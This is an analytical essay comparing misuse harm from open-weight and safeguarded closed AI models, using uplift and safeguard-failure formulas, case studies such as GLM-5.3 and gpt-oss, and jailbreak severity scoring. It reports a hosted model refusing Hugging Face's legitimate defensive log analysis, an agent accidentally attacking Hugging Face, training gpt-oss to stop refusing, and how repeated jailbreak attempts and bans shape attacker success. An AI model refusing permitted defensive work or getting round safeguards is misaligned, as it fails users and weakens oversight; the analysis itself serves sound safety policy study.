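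Lambert thinks the harm has been limited mainly because an attack needs several things to go right. He cites a test in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it using Firefox. A real attacker would still have to put such a site online and get victims to visit it. These steps are a reason to expect less harm from open models than their test scores suggest, but not to think that closed models are worse, because the steps are just as hard for someone using a closed model and so leave r unchanged.

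Scott Alexander's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on Astral Codex Ten, defends a similar position on different grounds. Alexander accepts that criminals will use open models for hacking and that the damage will run to billions of dollars. But hundreds of people are already hacked every day, and society can respond to this kind of harm as it appears. That approach works for frequent crimes that leave time to adapt but not for a single attack that could kill a great many people, so a low estimate of harm from hacking can't simply be carried over to biological weapons.

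### Whether open models help defenders more

Open models could cause more misuse and still do less net harm if they help enough defenders. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, Ng (2026) argues this from an incident in July 2026. OpenAI researchers were testing an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, and accidentally let it attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agent took tens of thousands of actions and gained access to some datasets and credentials. Hugging Face asked a commercially hosted model to analyse the logs of the attack, but the model refused on safety grounds. The company then ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so it also didn't have to send sensitive logs or credentials to anyone else.

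This case shows that safeguards can hinder defenders, because someone analysing an attack can look very much like someone planning one. It does not count as misuse of a closed model, since nobody set out to misuse one. The think tank CEPA concludes that AI can defend as well as it attacks, provided that safeguards don't get in the defenders' way.

Open models also reach people whom restricted programmes leave out. Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, argues in *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* that they give defenders the same class of capabilities that attackers can use, and that only a few wealthy organisations would otherwise have those capabilities. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* calls the restrictions on Mythos excessive and probably counterproductive for security in the long run. Lambert, in the April post, similarly thought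 it untenable for the world to rely on one private company to decide how secure the world's essential infrastructure is. He also asked whether organisations could retrain strong open models to harden their own software.

The benefit to defenders would have to be large to change the result in the ransomware example, where the weak open model adds $20 million of expected harm and the strong closed one adds $1.5 million. The open model would have to prevent $18.5 million more damage than the closed one. If a thousand companies used the open model for defence, most of them could use the closed one instead. If the closed model's safeguards blocked only a hundred of them, and the rest did equally well with either model, each of the hundred would have to avoid $185,000 of damage on average by using the open model.

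A developer can also reduce that number by turning away fewer defenders. Saxe wants American companies to release stronger open models, and also thinks the best hacking capabilities should be widely available in closed models, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse. This would have helped Hugging Face with the refusal, but not with keeping the logs private. The case for open weights is therefore strongest for defenders who can't share their data or can't get a developer's approval.

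Access to a model doesn't guarantee a better defence. *The dual use gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that an attacker can use one method against many weak targets, while each defender has to make a fix work in their own messy system. Small organisations, local governments and volunteers who maintain free software may not have the expertise or time to do this, even when the model is free. Saxe's point that defenders outnumber attackers is weaker if most defenders never use the tools.

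Keeping a model closed at first can help these people indirectly, because they benefit when someone else repairs the software they use. Fasano and colleagues write that selected partners with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had similar models. They acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too, but its release gave attackers the same capabilities on the same day.

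## The argument that the weaker open model does more harm

An open model can be worse than a closed one at every task and still do more harm, because anyone who wants its help can get it. According to this argument, the closed model's lead of a few months provides far too little extra uplift to outweigh its stronger safeguards.

By the formula, a closed model whose safeguards fail for 5% of attackers does more harm than the open model only if it gives more than 20 times as much uplift. If uplift doubles every 4.7 months, a 20-fold gap corresponds to a lead of about 20 months. In 2026, testers mostly measured leads of three to seven months.

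The lack of monitoring matters as much as the lack of refusals, because someone with a private copy can keep trying for weeks without risking a ban.

Saxe suggests in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that this kind of private use could change ordinary cybercrime. Criminals already have an underground economy, with brokers who sell access to networks, ways of moving money, and markets for attack tools. Most cybercrime isn't held back by any single difficult task, so a model that is fairly good at many tasks could be more useful to criminals than one that is very good at a few. Saxe imagines a criminal who manages a team of hacking agents and checks on them "between trips to the coffee machine". Criminals have used Claude in a similar way, but Anthropic could see that use and has documented it.

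If Saxe is right, r is small for the crimes that most criminals commit, and d is zero for those who run their own copy of a model. This argument about misuse doesn't have to lead to a ban on open models. Saxe still favours openness and wants American companies to release stronger ones.

### GLM-5.3 beside Claude Mythos Preview

GLM-5.3 is a good test of the argument because it came close to Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic had kept from the general public. Fasano and colleagues describe Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. An exploit is a program that uses a vulnerability to make a computer do something its owner didn't intend.

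For a while no other model could do much of this. Anthropic describes a benchmark of 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Every language model in the test could trigger the vulnerabilities, but taking control is much harder than triggering one. Mythos Preview ran code of its choice in 21 of the 41 cases, and no other model did so in any of them under the same conditions. If the open models of the time were also unable to do this, the break-even rate on this task was zero.

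By September 2026 this lead had nearly disappeared. Anthropic found GLM-5.3 almost as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits, according to the French news site Le Fil IA (2026), which published a machine-written summary of an article in The Decoder. According to the same summary, a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40.

Suppose "almost as good" means that GLM-5.3 builds nine working exploits for every ten that Mythos Preview builds, and that uplift is proportional to working exploits. Then r is about 1.11. If every attacker can get GLM-5.3's help, and the same number of attackers turn to each model, Mythos Preview's safeguards have to fail for 90 percent of attackers, the break-even rate, before it does as much harm as GLM-5.3.

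In Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3's safeguards, attackers' lowest success rate was 64 percent. Under the less extreme assumption that only this share of attackers get help from the open model, its expected harm falls in proportion, and the break-even rate becomes 0.64 × 90, or about 58 percent. But 64 percent is probably too low for q, since it leaves out attackers who try again or download a copy without safeguards.

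| Assumption about who gets GLM-5.3's help | Break-even rate, equal numbers of attackers | Break-even rate, twice as many use the closed model |
|---|---|---|
| 64 percent of attackers | 58% | 29% |
| All attackers | 90% | 45% |

Those attacks all failed against safeguarded Claude models, but that doesn't show that the closed model's q is zero. Even if 100 independent attempts all failed, the true success rate could still be about 3 percent per attempt, though that is far below 58 percent. With a 1 percent chance of success on each independent attempt, an attacker would need 87 attempts to have a 58 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

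One problem with this calculation is that it takes the uplift from one closed model and the safeguards from others. An ordinary criminal with an account couldn't use Mythos Preview and would have had to use a different Claude model. Mythos Preview was also about five months old by then, and newer closed models may have been better. Barry's estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on hacking better reflects the gap with the best closed models. With a seven-month lead and uplift doubling every 4.7 months, r is 2.8 and the break-even rate is 36 percent.

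Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.3, so it benefits if people believe open models are dangerous and its own safeguards work. It also chose the attacks, and a developer has probably already trained its models against the simple attacks its staff know about. That would make the difference between the models look larger than it would to an outside tester using different methods.

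CAISI has also confirmed the claim about GLM-5.3's capability. Its assessment came out on 17 September, twelve days before Anthropic's, and Fasano and colleagues quote its finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Le Fil IA also says that CAISI's tests support Anthropic's conclusions. CAISI doesn't sell models, but it belongs to a government that sees China as a rival in AI.

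Japan's AI Safety Institute also tested the model and found it more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security research firm Irregular ran it through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, but trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). So r may be close to 1 for building an exploit and much larger for carrying out a whole attack.

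None of these outside results bears on whether Claude's safeguards would hold against a determined attacker, and the argument depends on that too.

### A model that refused nothing

SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risk, compared GLM-5.2 with two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The Next Web reported the results in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind on hacking and biology tasks, and it refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks SaferAI set it. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it.

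This is close to the comparison the argument depends on, between a slightly weaker model that always helps and a slightly stronger one that usually doesn't. However, it's unclear how many times more uplift the stronger model could give. Opus 4.7 wouldn't complete the benchmark, so any estimate of its lead in hacking has to come from other tests. "Dual-use" also covers a lot of legitimate research. A model that answers every question about viruses may be helping students and vaccine makers almost all the time, and its willingness to answer is little evidence of whether it could help someone make a weapon.

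GLM-5.2 didn't refuse SaferAI's tasks, but CAISI, which is part of NIST, reported that the model was potentially harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open models (NIST, 2026). These findings are compatible because jailbreaking tests measure whether an attacker can get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse.

Some closed models are less strict than Opus 4.7. The Next Web also mentions that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal bypasses in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. If a closed model's safeguards can be bypassed that easily, its q could be high enough for even a short lead to matter. The argument is therefore much stronger when the open model is compared with the best-protected closed models than with closed models in general.

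### Deaths from a biological weapon

The harm from hacking comes from many crimes, most of them small, while the harm from biological weapons would come from very few events, perhaps only one. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates the expected deaths from publishing the weights of a model that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons.

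Greenblatt wrote the essay soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic had said it couldn't rule out that Opus 4 would significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Greenblatt compares a world where models at that level are available as open weights with one where no such open models exist and closed models at that level have good safeguards against this kind of help.

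Greenblatt estimates that the open models would cause about 100,000 extra deaths a year in expectation, with a lot of uncertainty. Nearly all of these expected deaths come from a small chance of a very large disaster. Greenblatt uses COVID-19, which killed around 30 million people, as the example of a lethal pandemic, and thinks the open models would raise the yearly chance of something similar by "somewhat more than 0.1%".

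If the yearly chance is exactly 0.1 percent, a pandemic that kills 30 million people gives 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 requires either a yearly chance of about 0.33 percent or some chance of pandemics much worse than COVID-19. Greenblatt expects the harm to be heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, extreme events make up much of the average. One reason is that an early, widely publicized attack might inspire others, as mass shootings have. The estimate depends heavily on how many people with at least some competence want to carry out such an attack, and nobody knows that number. Greenblatt believes experts in the field would give similar figures, but one commenter asked where the 0.1 percent came from and thought it too low.

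At $1 million to $10 million per death, the expected damage is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt doubts that releasing a model's weights adds that much economic benefit over keeping the model closed.

Suppose a more capable closed model gives would-be attackers twice the uplift of the open model, and its safeguards fail for one in a hundred of them. It would add about 2,000 expected deaths a year, compared with the 100,000 from the open model. The two would do equal harm only if the safeguards failed for half the attackers. But a model that could help design new pathogens might give far more than twice the uplift. If it gave 50 times as much, the two would do equal harm at a failure rate of 2 percent. Greenblatt expects deaths to keep rising as models go beyond the amateur-weapon threshold, so a short lead in months could still produce a large r in biology if it included a jump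 of this kind.

Open models may already have reached the level in question. If SaferAI is right that GLM-5.2 is only a few months behind Opus 4.7 in biology, it is probably ahead of Opus 4, which is much older. That wouldn't show that GLM-5.2 can significantly help an amateur, because Anthropic never established that Opus 4 could, only that it couldn't rule this out.

### Why Greenblatt doesn't campaign against open weights

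Despite expecting so many deaths, Greenblatt advises people who worry most about AI takeover not to campaign against open models at this level. Greenblatt puts the chance of takeover, meaning future AI systems escaping human control, at roughly 30 percent. Researchers outside the AI companies can study an open model's internal workings and retrain it however they like, which may help them learn to control more powerful systems. Open models also make the public more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt thinks these benefits probably outweigh the deaths, and that a fight with supporters of open models would be politically damaging.

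The essay doesn't endorse releasing the weights either. It describes release as "a large tax in blood" in exchange for an uncertain reduction in a later risk. Greenblatt would also change position if models were more capable, for instance if one could speed up AI research by about half.

Greenblatt accepts that open weights would do more harm through misuse but makes an exception because of the risk of AI takeover. Someone who thinks takeover is unlikely, or expects companies to handle it well, has no reason to make that exception. Commenters also questioned the benefits. One had looked for safety research using the weights of DeepSeek's largest models and found very little, because researchers mostly used much smaller ones. If that is typical, a company could publish small models, keep its best one closed, and lose little of the benefit. Greenblatt agreed that the benefit was uncertain but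 expected researchers to use larger models over time.

Some measures could also reduce the deaths without keeping every model closed. Greenblatt guesses that leaving dangerous virology out of an open model's training data might cut the risk to a half or a third. This would reduce only the open model's uplift, so it would also lower the break-even rate. Companies that make DNA to order could check orders and customers much more carefully, which Greenblatt thinks could remove most of the risk at this level of capability. Those checks would hinder attackers equally whichever model they used, so r wouldn't change.

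### Hardware, skill and the benefit to defenders

A common reply is that few criminals can run a large model. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, the same as GLM-5.2, according to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026). Lambert roughly estimates that a model with 8 trillion parameters needs a hundred chips. At that ratio, GLM-5.3 would need nine or ten data-centre chips, which would cost a little under $1,000 a day. The Flash version has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and would need about four chips, at about $400 a day.

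This is too much for most teenagers, but a ransomware gang could afford it. A given level of skill also requires less hardware over time. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by giving the GLM-5.2 design more training after the initial stage, without making it larger, and the Japanese tests suggest that this more than doubled its ability to write attack code. Anyone who could run GLM-5.2 could run GLM-5.3 on the same machines.

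The model most dangerous to the public is one small enough to run privately and good enough to be useful. People who can't afford the chips to run a very large open model depend on a host, which may monitor them, so estimates that set q near 1 and d near 0 for every user of such a model overstate the harm.

Skill is a bigger obstacle than hardware for long attacks. GLM-5.3 failed ten of Irregular's 13 scenarios every time, so an attacker using it for similar attacks would often have to finish them without its help. The software around the model, called the harness, also matters. In a hacking test by the security company Graphistry, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 challenges, while Claude Opus in Graphistry's own harness solved 35, according to eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. If the whole difference came from the models and uplift followed the scores, r would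 be only 1.25. Some of the difference probably came from the harness, which would make r even smaller.

Open models help defenders too. When the security company Semgrep tested how well models find a common flaw that lets one user see another's data, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 39 percent on a measure that counts both missed flaws and false alarms. Two set-ups using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, scored 37 and 28 percent. On this task the open model was at least as good for a defender, who could use it without a provider's permission. Semgrep's own purpose-built system scored 53 to 61 percent, so defenders who can build good tools around a model get much more from it than those who only download one.

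Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stopped one attack on the company could stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Papadatos has a point about hospitals, but a large software company can use the model to fix a flaw once for all its customers, including hospitals. So how much defenders gain depends on whether the software's maintainers act before attackers do.

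Z.ai tried to give defenders a head start. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks and let selected security partners use the model in controlled environments. Two weeks is enough time to find vulnerabilities but often not enough to install the fixes everywhere, and Z.ai could not take the weights back once it had released them.

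### Willing models and actual victims

Most of the evidence for this argument comes from tests of what models will do and how well they do it. These tests help to estimate q and r, the quantities that determine which model is worse. They don't measure how many people want to attack someone, how many of them use an open model, or how much damage they do.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* mentions a version of this objection. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, but its launch didn't lead to a catastrophe. Lambert similarly thought the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked. But GPT-5.5 is a closed model with safeguards, which may be why there was no catastrophe. The months since GLM-5.3's release are a better test of what happens without safeguards, though a short one.

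People can learn almost nothing about the risk of biological weapons by waiting to see what happens. If open models add a 0.33 percent chance of a terrible pandemic each year, there is still a 97 percent chance that ten years will pass without one caused by them. One commenter on Greenblatt's essay pointed out that terrorists could already do a lot of damage with few resources and mostly don't try. Greenblatt agreed that this makes the risk much smaller, but replied that a few slightly competent attempts would be enough to justify a probability that low.

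## The argument that only added harm counts

The comparisons so far mostly treat each model as the only one available to attackers. But someone whom a closed model refuses can download an open one, and someone who already has the open model gains less from the closed one than its full uplift. Some researchers therefore judge a model only by its marginal harm, meaning the harm it adds beyond what attackers could do with the tools they already have. If they are right, both earlier arguments can overstate the harm a model causes, because they count its full uplift.

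### Studies that left out the comparison

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (February 2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out how to measure this added harm. Researchers at the time were reaching opposite conclusions about whether open models helped people run scams, spread disinformation or make weapons. Kapoor and colleagues thought this was partly because each study had analysed a different part of the problem.

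Their framework has six steps. The analyst names the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have, then describes the risk that exists without open models and the defences already in place, such as spam filters. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily defenders could respond to the added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. The analyst can also compare an open model with a closed one, but Kapoor and colleagues warned against assuming that the closed one is safe.

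They checked seven studies, each about a different kind of misuse, against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. An incomplete study could still be right about the danger, but it couldn't show by itself that open models had made things worse. For example, an open model might give accurate information about a pandemic virus that anyone could also find online.

The framework doesn't always favour open models. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to automated searches for software vulnerabilities and judged the added risk low, because attackers had used other automated tools for years and there was no known case of anyone succeeding with an open model. But they judged the added risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but open models let people with no special skill make them, in some cases on a phone.

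The result for software vulnerabilities is now out of date. It was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence wouldn't change dramatically. By September 2026 anyone could download GLM-5.3, which was almost as good as Claude Mythos Preview at building working attacks. The method can still be sound, because an analyst repeating it today would start from different facts.

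### When attackers can use both models

Suppose every attacker tries the closed model first and falls back on the open one if that fails. A share q of them get the closed model's uplift, and the rest get the open model's. The expected harm per attacker is

H(both) = q × u_closed + (1 − q) × u_open

Suppose the closed model's uplift is 10 and the open model's is 1, in any unit of harm, and the closed model's safeguards fail against 5 percent of attackers. The closed model alone does 0.5 of harm and the open model alone does 1. Together they do 0.5 + 0.95, or 1.45, because the other 95 percent of attackers use the open model. The closed model therefore adds 0.45 if the open one is already available, while the open model adds 0.95 if the closed one is already available.

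| Campaign failure rate | Closed model alone | Open model alone | Both | Added by the closed model | Added by the open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 1 | 1.45 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 1 | 1 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 2 | 1 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The break-even rate is 10 percent, or 1/r, just as it was when each model stood alone. To see why, set the two additions equal:

q × (u_closed − u_open) = (1 − q) × u_open

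The term q × u_open appears on both sides with a minus sign and cancels, leaving q = u_open / u_closed.

This holds even if the formula for H(both) is wrong. The closed model adds H(both) minus the open model's harm, and the open model adds H(both) minus the closed model's harm. Both figures start from the same H(both), so the model that does more harm alone also adds more harm when the other is already available. Counting only added harm therefore changes how much harm is attributed to each model, but not which model is worse, as long as the analyst measures both in the same way.

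People who count only added harm often judge two models by different standards because one came out first. They blame the earlier model for its full uplift and the later one only for what it adds. Suppose a closed model gives attackers twice the uplift of an open model without safeguards, but the closed model's safeguards fail for half of attackers. Each model alone would cause one unit of harm. Together they would cause 1.5, because the attackers who get past the closed model's safeguards would use that model and the rest would use the open one. Whichever model came out first would seem twice as harmful as the other, though each would cause the same harm alone.

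The formula also gives the amount of harm that the closed model's safeguards prevent. Without the safeguards, every attacker would get the full uplift of 10. With the safeguards and the open model available, the harm is 1.45, so the safeguards prevent 8.55. If the open model's uplift were 9 instead of 1, they would prevent only 0.95. A capable open model therefore causes harm of its own and also makes closed models' safeguards less useful. It makes bans less useful too, because a banned customer can switch to it.

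Not every blocked attacker will switch easily to another model. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, point out that attackers may not know which model would help them, and that moving from a closed model to an open one can be difficult. Suppose the open model also has an uplift of 10, but only half of the blocked attackers manage to use it. The harm is then 5.25 per attacker. If the closed model's developer removed its safeguards because the open model seemed to make them pointless, the harm would rise to 10.

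Joint harm can also be higher than the formula gives, because attackers can combine a strong safeguarded model with a weak unguarded one, using each for the parts of the job it will do. Williams and colleagues think attackers would probably get some extra benefit from using two risky models together. If combining them doubled what blocked attackers gain, from 1 to 2, the joint harm in the first example would be 2.4. The closed model would then add 1.4 instead of 0.45, even though its safeguards would fail no more often. Testers would miss this added harm if they studied each model separately.

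### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

The study that OpenAI published with gpt-oss in August 2025 is one of the most detailed attempts to measure added harm before a release. OpenAI's researchers made the model as dangerous as they could, reasoning that a determined attacker would do the same. They assumed that this attacker had machine learning expertise and millions of dollars for computing, but could not build such a model from scratch.

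The researchers first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly zero, with no loss of general ability. For biology, they then trained it on specialist data and taught it to use a web browser better. For hacking, they trained it on 264 practice challenges.

They compared the result with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with the closed model o3. In the biology tests they used a version of o3 that didn't refuse, to represent what an attacker might get by bypassing its safeguards. In effect, they assumed that o3's safeguards fail 100 percent of the time, which makes an open release look less harmful than it is.

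On OpenAI's own four biology tests, the tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. It was generally the best of the open models, but often by a small margin. In further tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. Its real lead over other open models may have been smaller, since OpenAI didn't give those models the same harmful training.

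The hacking results were weaker. Extra training barely helped, and no version of gpt-oss scored higher than o3. None of the models, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries at each professional-level challenge to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker searching through downloaded code could tolerate that many failures, but one trying to stay hidden on a live network probably couldn't.

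OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to what open models could already do in biology, and the findings contributed to its decision to publish the weights. It had also checked the absolute level of danger, and its safety advisers concluded that even the tuned model didn't reach the company's "High" level in biology or hacking, according to OpenAI's *gpt oss model card*. In biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

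The comparison with o3 is better evidence about absolute danger than about added harm. OpenAI had already placed o3 below "High", so a model that did no better than o3 was probably below "High" too. The comparison with other open models matters more for added harm, because attackers could already download those models.

Both points of comparison have since changed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, places the company's closed model Astra at the "Critical" level for hacking. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. An open model could be much less capable at hacking than Astra and still be far more dangerous than gpt-oss. Open models have also improved, so a new one that only matched GLM-5.3 at hacking would add little to what attackers can already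 download, and could pass the same test of added harm that gpt-oss passed.

Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, still uses closed models as a yardstick. Its *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, recommends the most intensive checks for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and standardized evaluation and shared safety guidance for those that only equal them. But an open model that only equals a closed one can add a great deal of harm if few attackers can get past the closed model's safeguards. In the first example, publishing an open model as capable as the closed one would raise total harm from 1.45 to 10. The framework partly compensates for this by recommending that developers treat open models as dangerous at a lower level of capability than closed ones.

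### Scoring a bypass by what it adds

The same reasoning applies when a closed model's safeguards fail. In 2026, after returning the withdrawn Claude Fable 5 to service, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which rates how serious a bypass is from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

Four scores determine the level:

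- Capability gain is how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- Breadth is how many kinds of target or task it works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the bypass into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could find or obtain the method.

The scores add up to a provisional level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the bypass gets CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use.

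In terms of the two-model formula, capability gain is close to u_closed minus what the attacker could have got elsewhere. The other scores mostly concern how many attackers could benefit and how much they could do with the method. A failure rate alone doesn't measure any of this. Two closed models could let through the same share of harmful requests, even if one gives instructions that any search engine would find and the other produces an attack that no other tool could.

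Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. If someone had bypassed a model's safeguards that month and got it to find the flaw, the capability gain would have been large, because no other tool could find it. Today the gain would be zero, because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it. The severity would therefore drop to CJS-0, even though the model's output would be essentially the same.

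This makes sense for Log4Shell. An attacker learns nothing new from a model that reports a famous flaw, and defenders have had years to repair it. The result is harder to accept when the baseline rises because another company has published a dangerous model. Suppose a bypass lets attackers use Fable 5 to build an attack that no other available model can build, and a month later someone releases an open model that can build it too. Fable 5's capability gain falls to zero, but potential victims are no safer, and more people can attack them.

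Anthropic uses a similar comparison to decide what Fable 5 should block. It aims to stop the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find, and it treats those that other models can find as lower risk. It still blocks many lower-risk requests as a precaution. When a closed model allows such requests, defenders can use it to find and repair flaws that attackers could find anyway. But a developer has an interest in concluding that a failure of its own safeguards added no harm, so the choice of comparison tools needs outside scrutiny. Anthropic has asked industry, governments and researchers to criticise the draft.

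### Many small steps

Suppose each new open model gives attackers 10 percent more uplift than the last. A reviewer who compares each release with the one before might approve all of them. After 24 releases, the uplift would be almost ten times its starting level, and each developer would be responsible for only a small part of the rise.

Bengio and colleagues raised this objection in the first edition of their report, in January 2025, using the story of a frog that doesn't notice its water heating up. They argued that companies or regulators must first decide how much risk is tolerable, then measure each addition against that fixed limit. OpenAI's researchers similarly warned in the gpt-oss study that a series of open releases could reach high or critical levels of danger "even without any clear step change improvements".

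Stating added risk as a percentage makes the problem worse. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. In the example of the 24 releases, if the uplift starts at 1 and each release raises it by 10 percent, the first release adds 0.1 and the last adds about 0.9, so the last does about nine times as much harm.

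Measuring added harm can still work despite this objection, because the additions sum to the total and anyone who kept a running record would see the rise. The danger is in approving each step separately without ever checking the sum. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two possible baselines: a world without modern AI, for example one with only the technology of 2023, and a world that includes the most dangerous models already available. A comparison with the first would show the whole rise, while a comparison with the second would show only the latest step. Developers have been inconsistent about saying which they use, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that organisations still have no common baseline.

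Z.ai and Concordia AI accept the point in their framework. They warn that small increases can compound even when each release looks acceptable, and ask developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold. This is a useful concession because Z.ai publishes strong open models, but such a review can affect only later releases.

Some developers of closed models not only measure added harm but also make their safeguards depend on it. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred in some way to the risk of their models relative to competitors' models. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. OpenAI's policy allowed this only if the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the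 overall risk, and required OpenAI to announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

The least careful company can then set the standard for the rest. A company may also misjudge a rival, since it can't easily see all of the rival's safeguards or measure how well they work. As the example with the 5.25 shows, lowering safeguards can nearly double the harm even when an equally capable open model is available, if many attackers wouldn't have used that model.

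A harder problem arises when two companies publish equally dangerous open models. If each model has an uplift of 1 and attackers gain nothing from having both, removing only one would change nothing. Each company can truthfully say that its model adds no harm, though the two together add an uplift of 1. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who gets mesothelioma, a cancer, after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. No single mine could have prevented the illness by taking precautions, but courts in some countries would still hold every mine liable.

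The right measure therefore depends on who is deciding. A developer choosing whether to publish one more model can't undo earlier releases, so it needs to know the added harm, including harm from attackers who don't yet use the alternatives. A government that can set rules for every developer can prevent a whole series of releases, so it needs to know their total harm.

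## How often safeguards fail

The comparison requires the campaign failure rate, q, the share of attackers who eventually get the help they need. Testers almost never measure it. They publish failure rates per request, per task, per method of attack or per hour of expert work, and these rates can differ widely for the same model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of Claude Fable 5, gives several such rates. Fable 5 gave harmful help on about 3 percent of single harmful requests. An automated attacker got it to complete 5 percent of a set of short hacking tasks. People in a public bounty programme spent about 1,000 hours attacking very similar safeguards and didn't find a universal bypass, a single method that works on many kinds of harmful request.

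Even a single experiment can give more than one failure rate. Franco (2026), who heads a security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, attacked Fable 5 and the older Claude Opus 4.8 with software that made hundreds of thousands of attempts to achieve 7,826 harmful aims. An attempt counted as a success only if at least two of three AI judges agreed that it had worked. The software succeeded 702 times against Fable 5 and 1,620 times against Opus 4.8. If each success was for a different aim, Fable 5's safeguards failed for 9 percent of the aims. If the software made at least 100,000 attempts on Fable 5, the safeguards failed in at most about 0.7 percent of attempts. Neither rate is q, because no real attacker has 7,826 aims.

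### From requests to attackers

Suppose safeguards let through a share p of harmful requests, an attacker needs only one answer, and each try is independent of the others. The chance of at least one success in n tries is

q = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.3 percent, q is about 26 percent after 100 tries and about 95 percent after 1,000.

*International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that in developers' own tests, attackers with ten tries got past safeguards about half the time. If the tries were independent, each had about a 7 percent chance of success. A developer could therefore report the same safeguards as about 93 percent effective against a single try or about 50 percent effective against ten.

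Independence is a strong assumption. If safeguards always let through the same three requests in every thousand and always stop the rest, the request failure rate is still 0.3 percent, but trying again doesn't help an attacker. In that case, q is the share of attackers who need an answer to one of the requests that get through. Real safeguards are somewhere between this case and full independence, because rewording a request sometimes helps.

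Failed tries can also cost the attacker an account. Suppose each failed try leads to a ban with chance b. Every try then ends the campaign in success with chance p, ends it in a ban with chance (1 − p)b, or leaves the attacker free to try again. If the attacker never gives up, the campaign must end in one of the first two ways, so

q = p / (p + (1 − p)b)

Monitoring can matter more than refusals, because bans limit how many times a user can try. Suppose each attempt to get past the safeguards has a 1 percent chance of succeeding and a 5 percent chance of getting the user banned. A user who keeps trying then has about a 17 percent chance of succeeding before being banned. Without bans, that chance would approach 100 percent with enough attempts. If the chance of a ban per attempt is 1 percent instead of 5, the user's chance of success is about 50 percent, and if it is 20 percent, the chance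 of success is about 5 percent.

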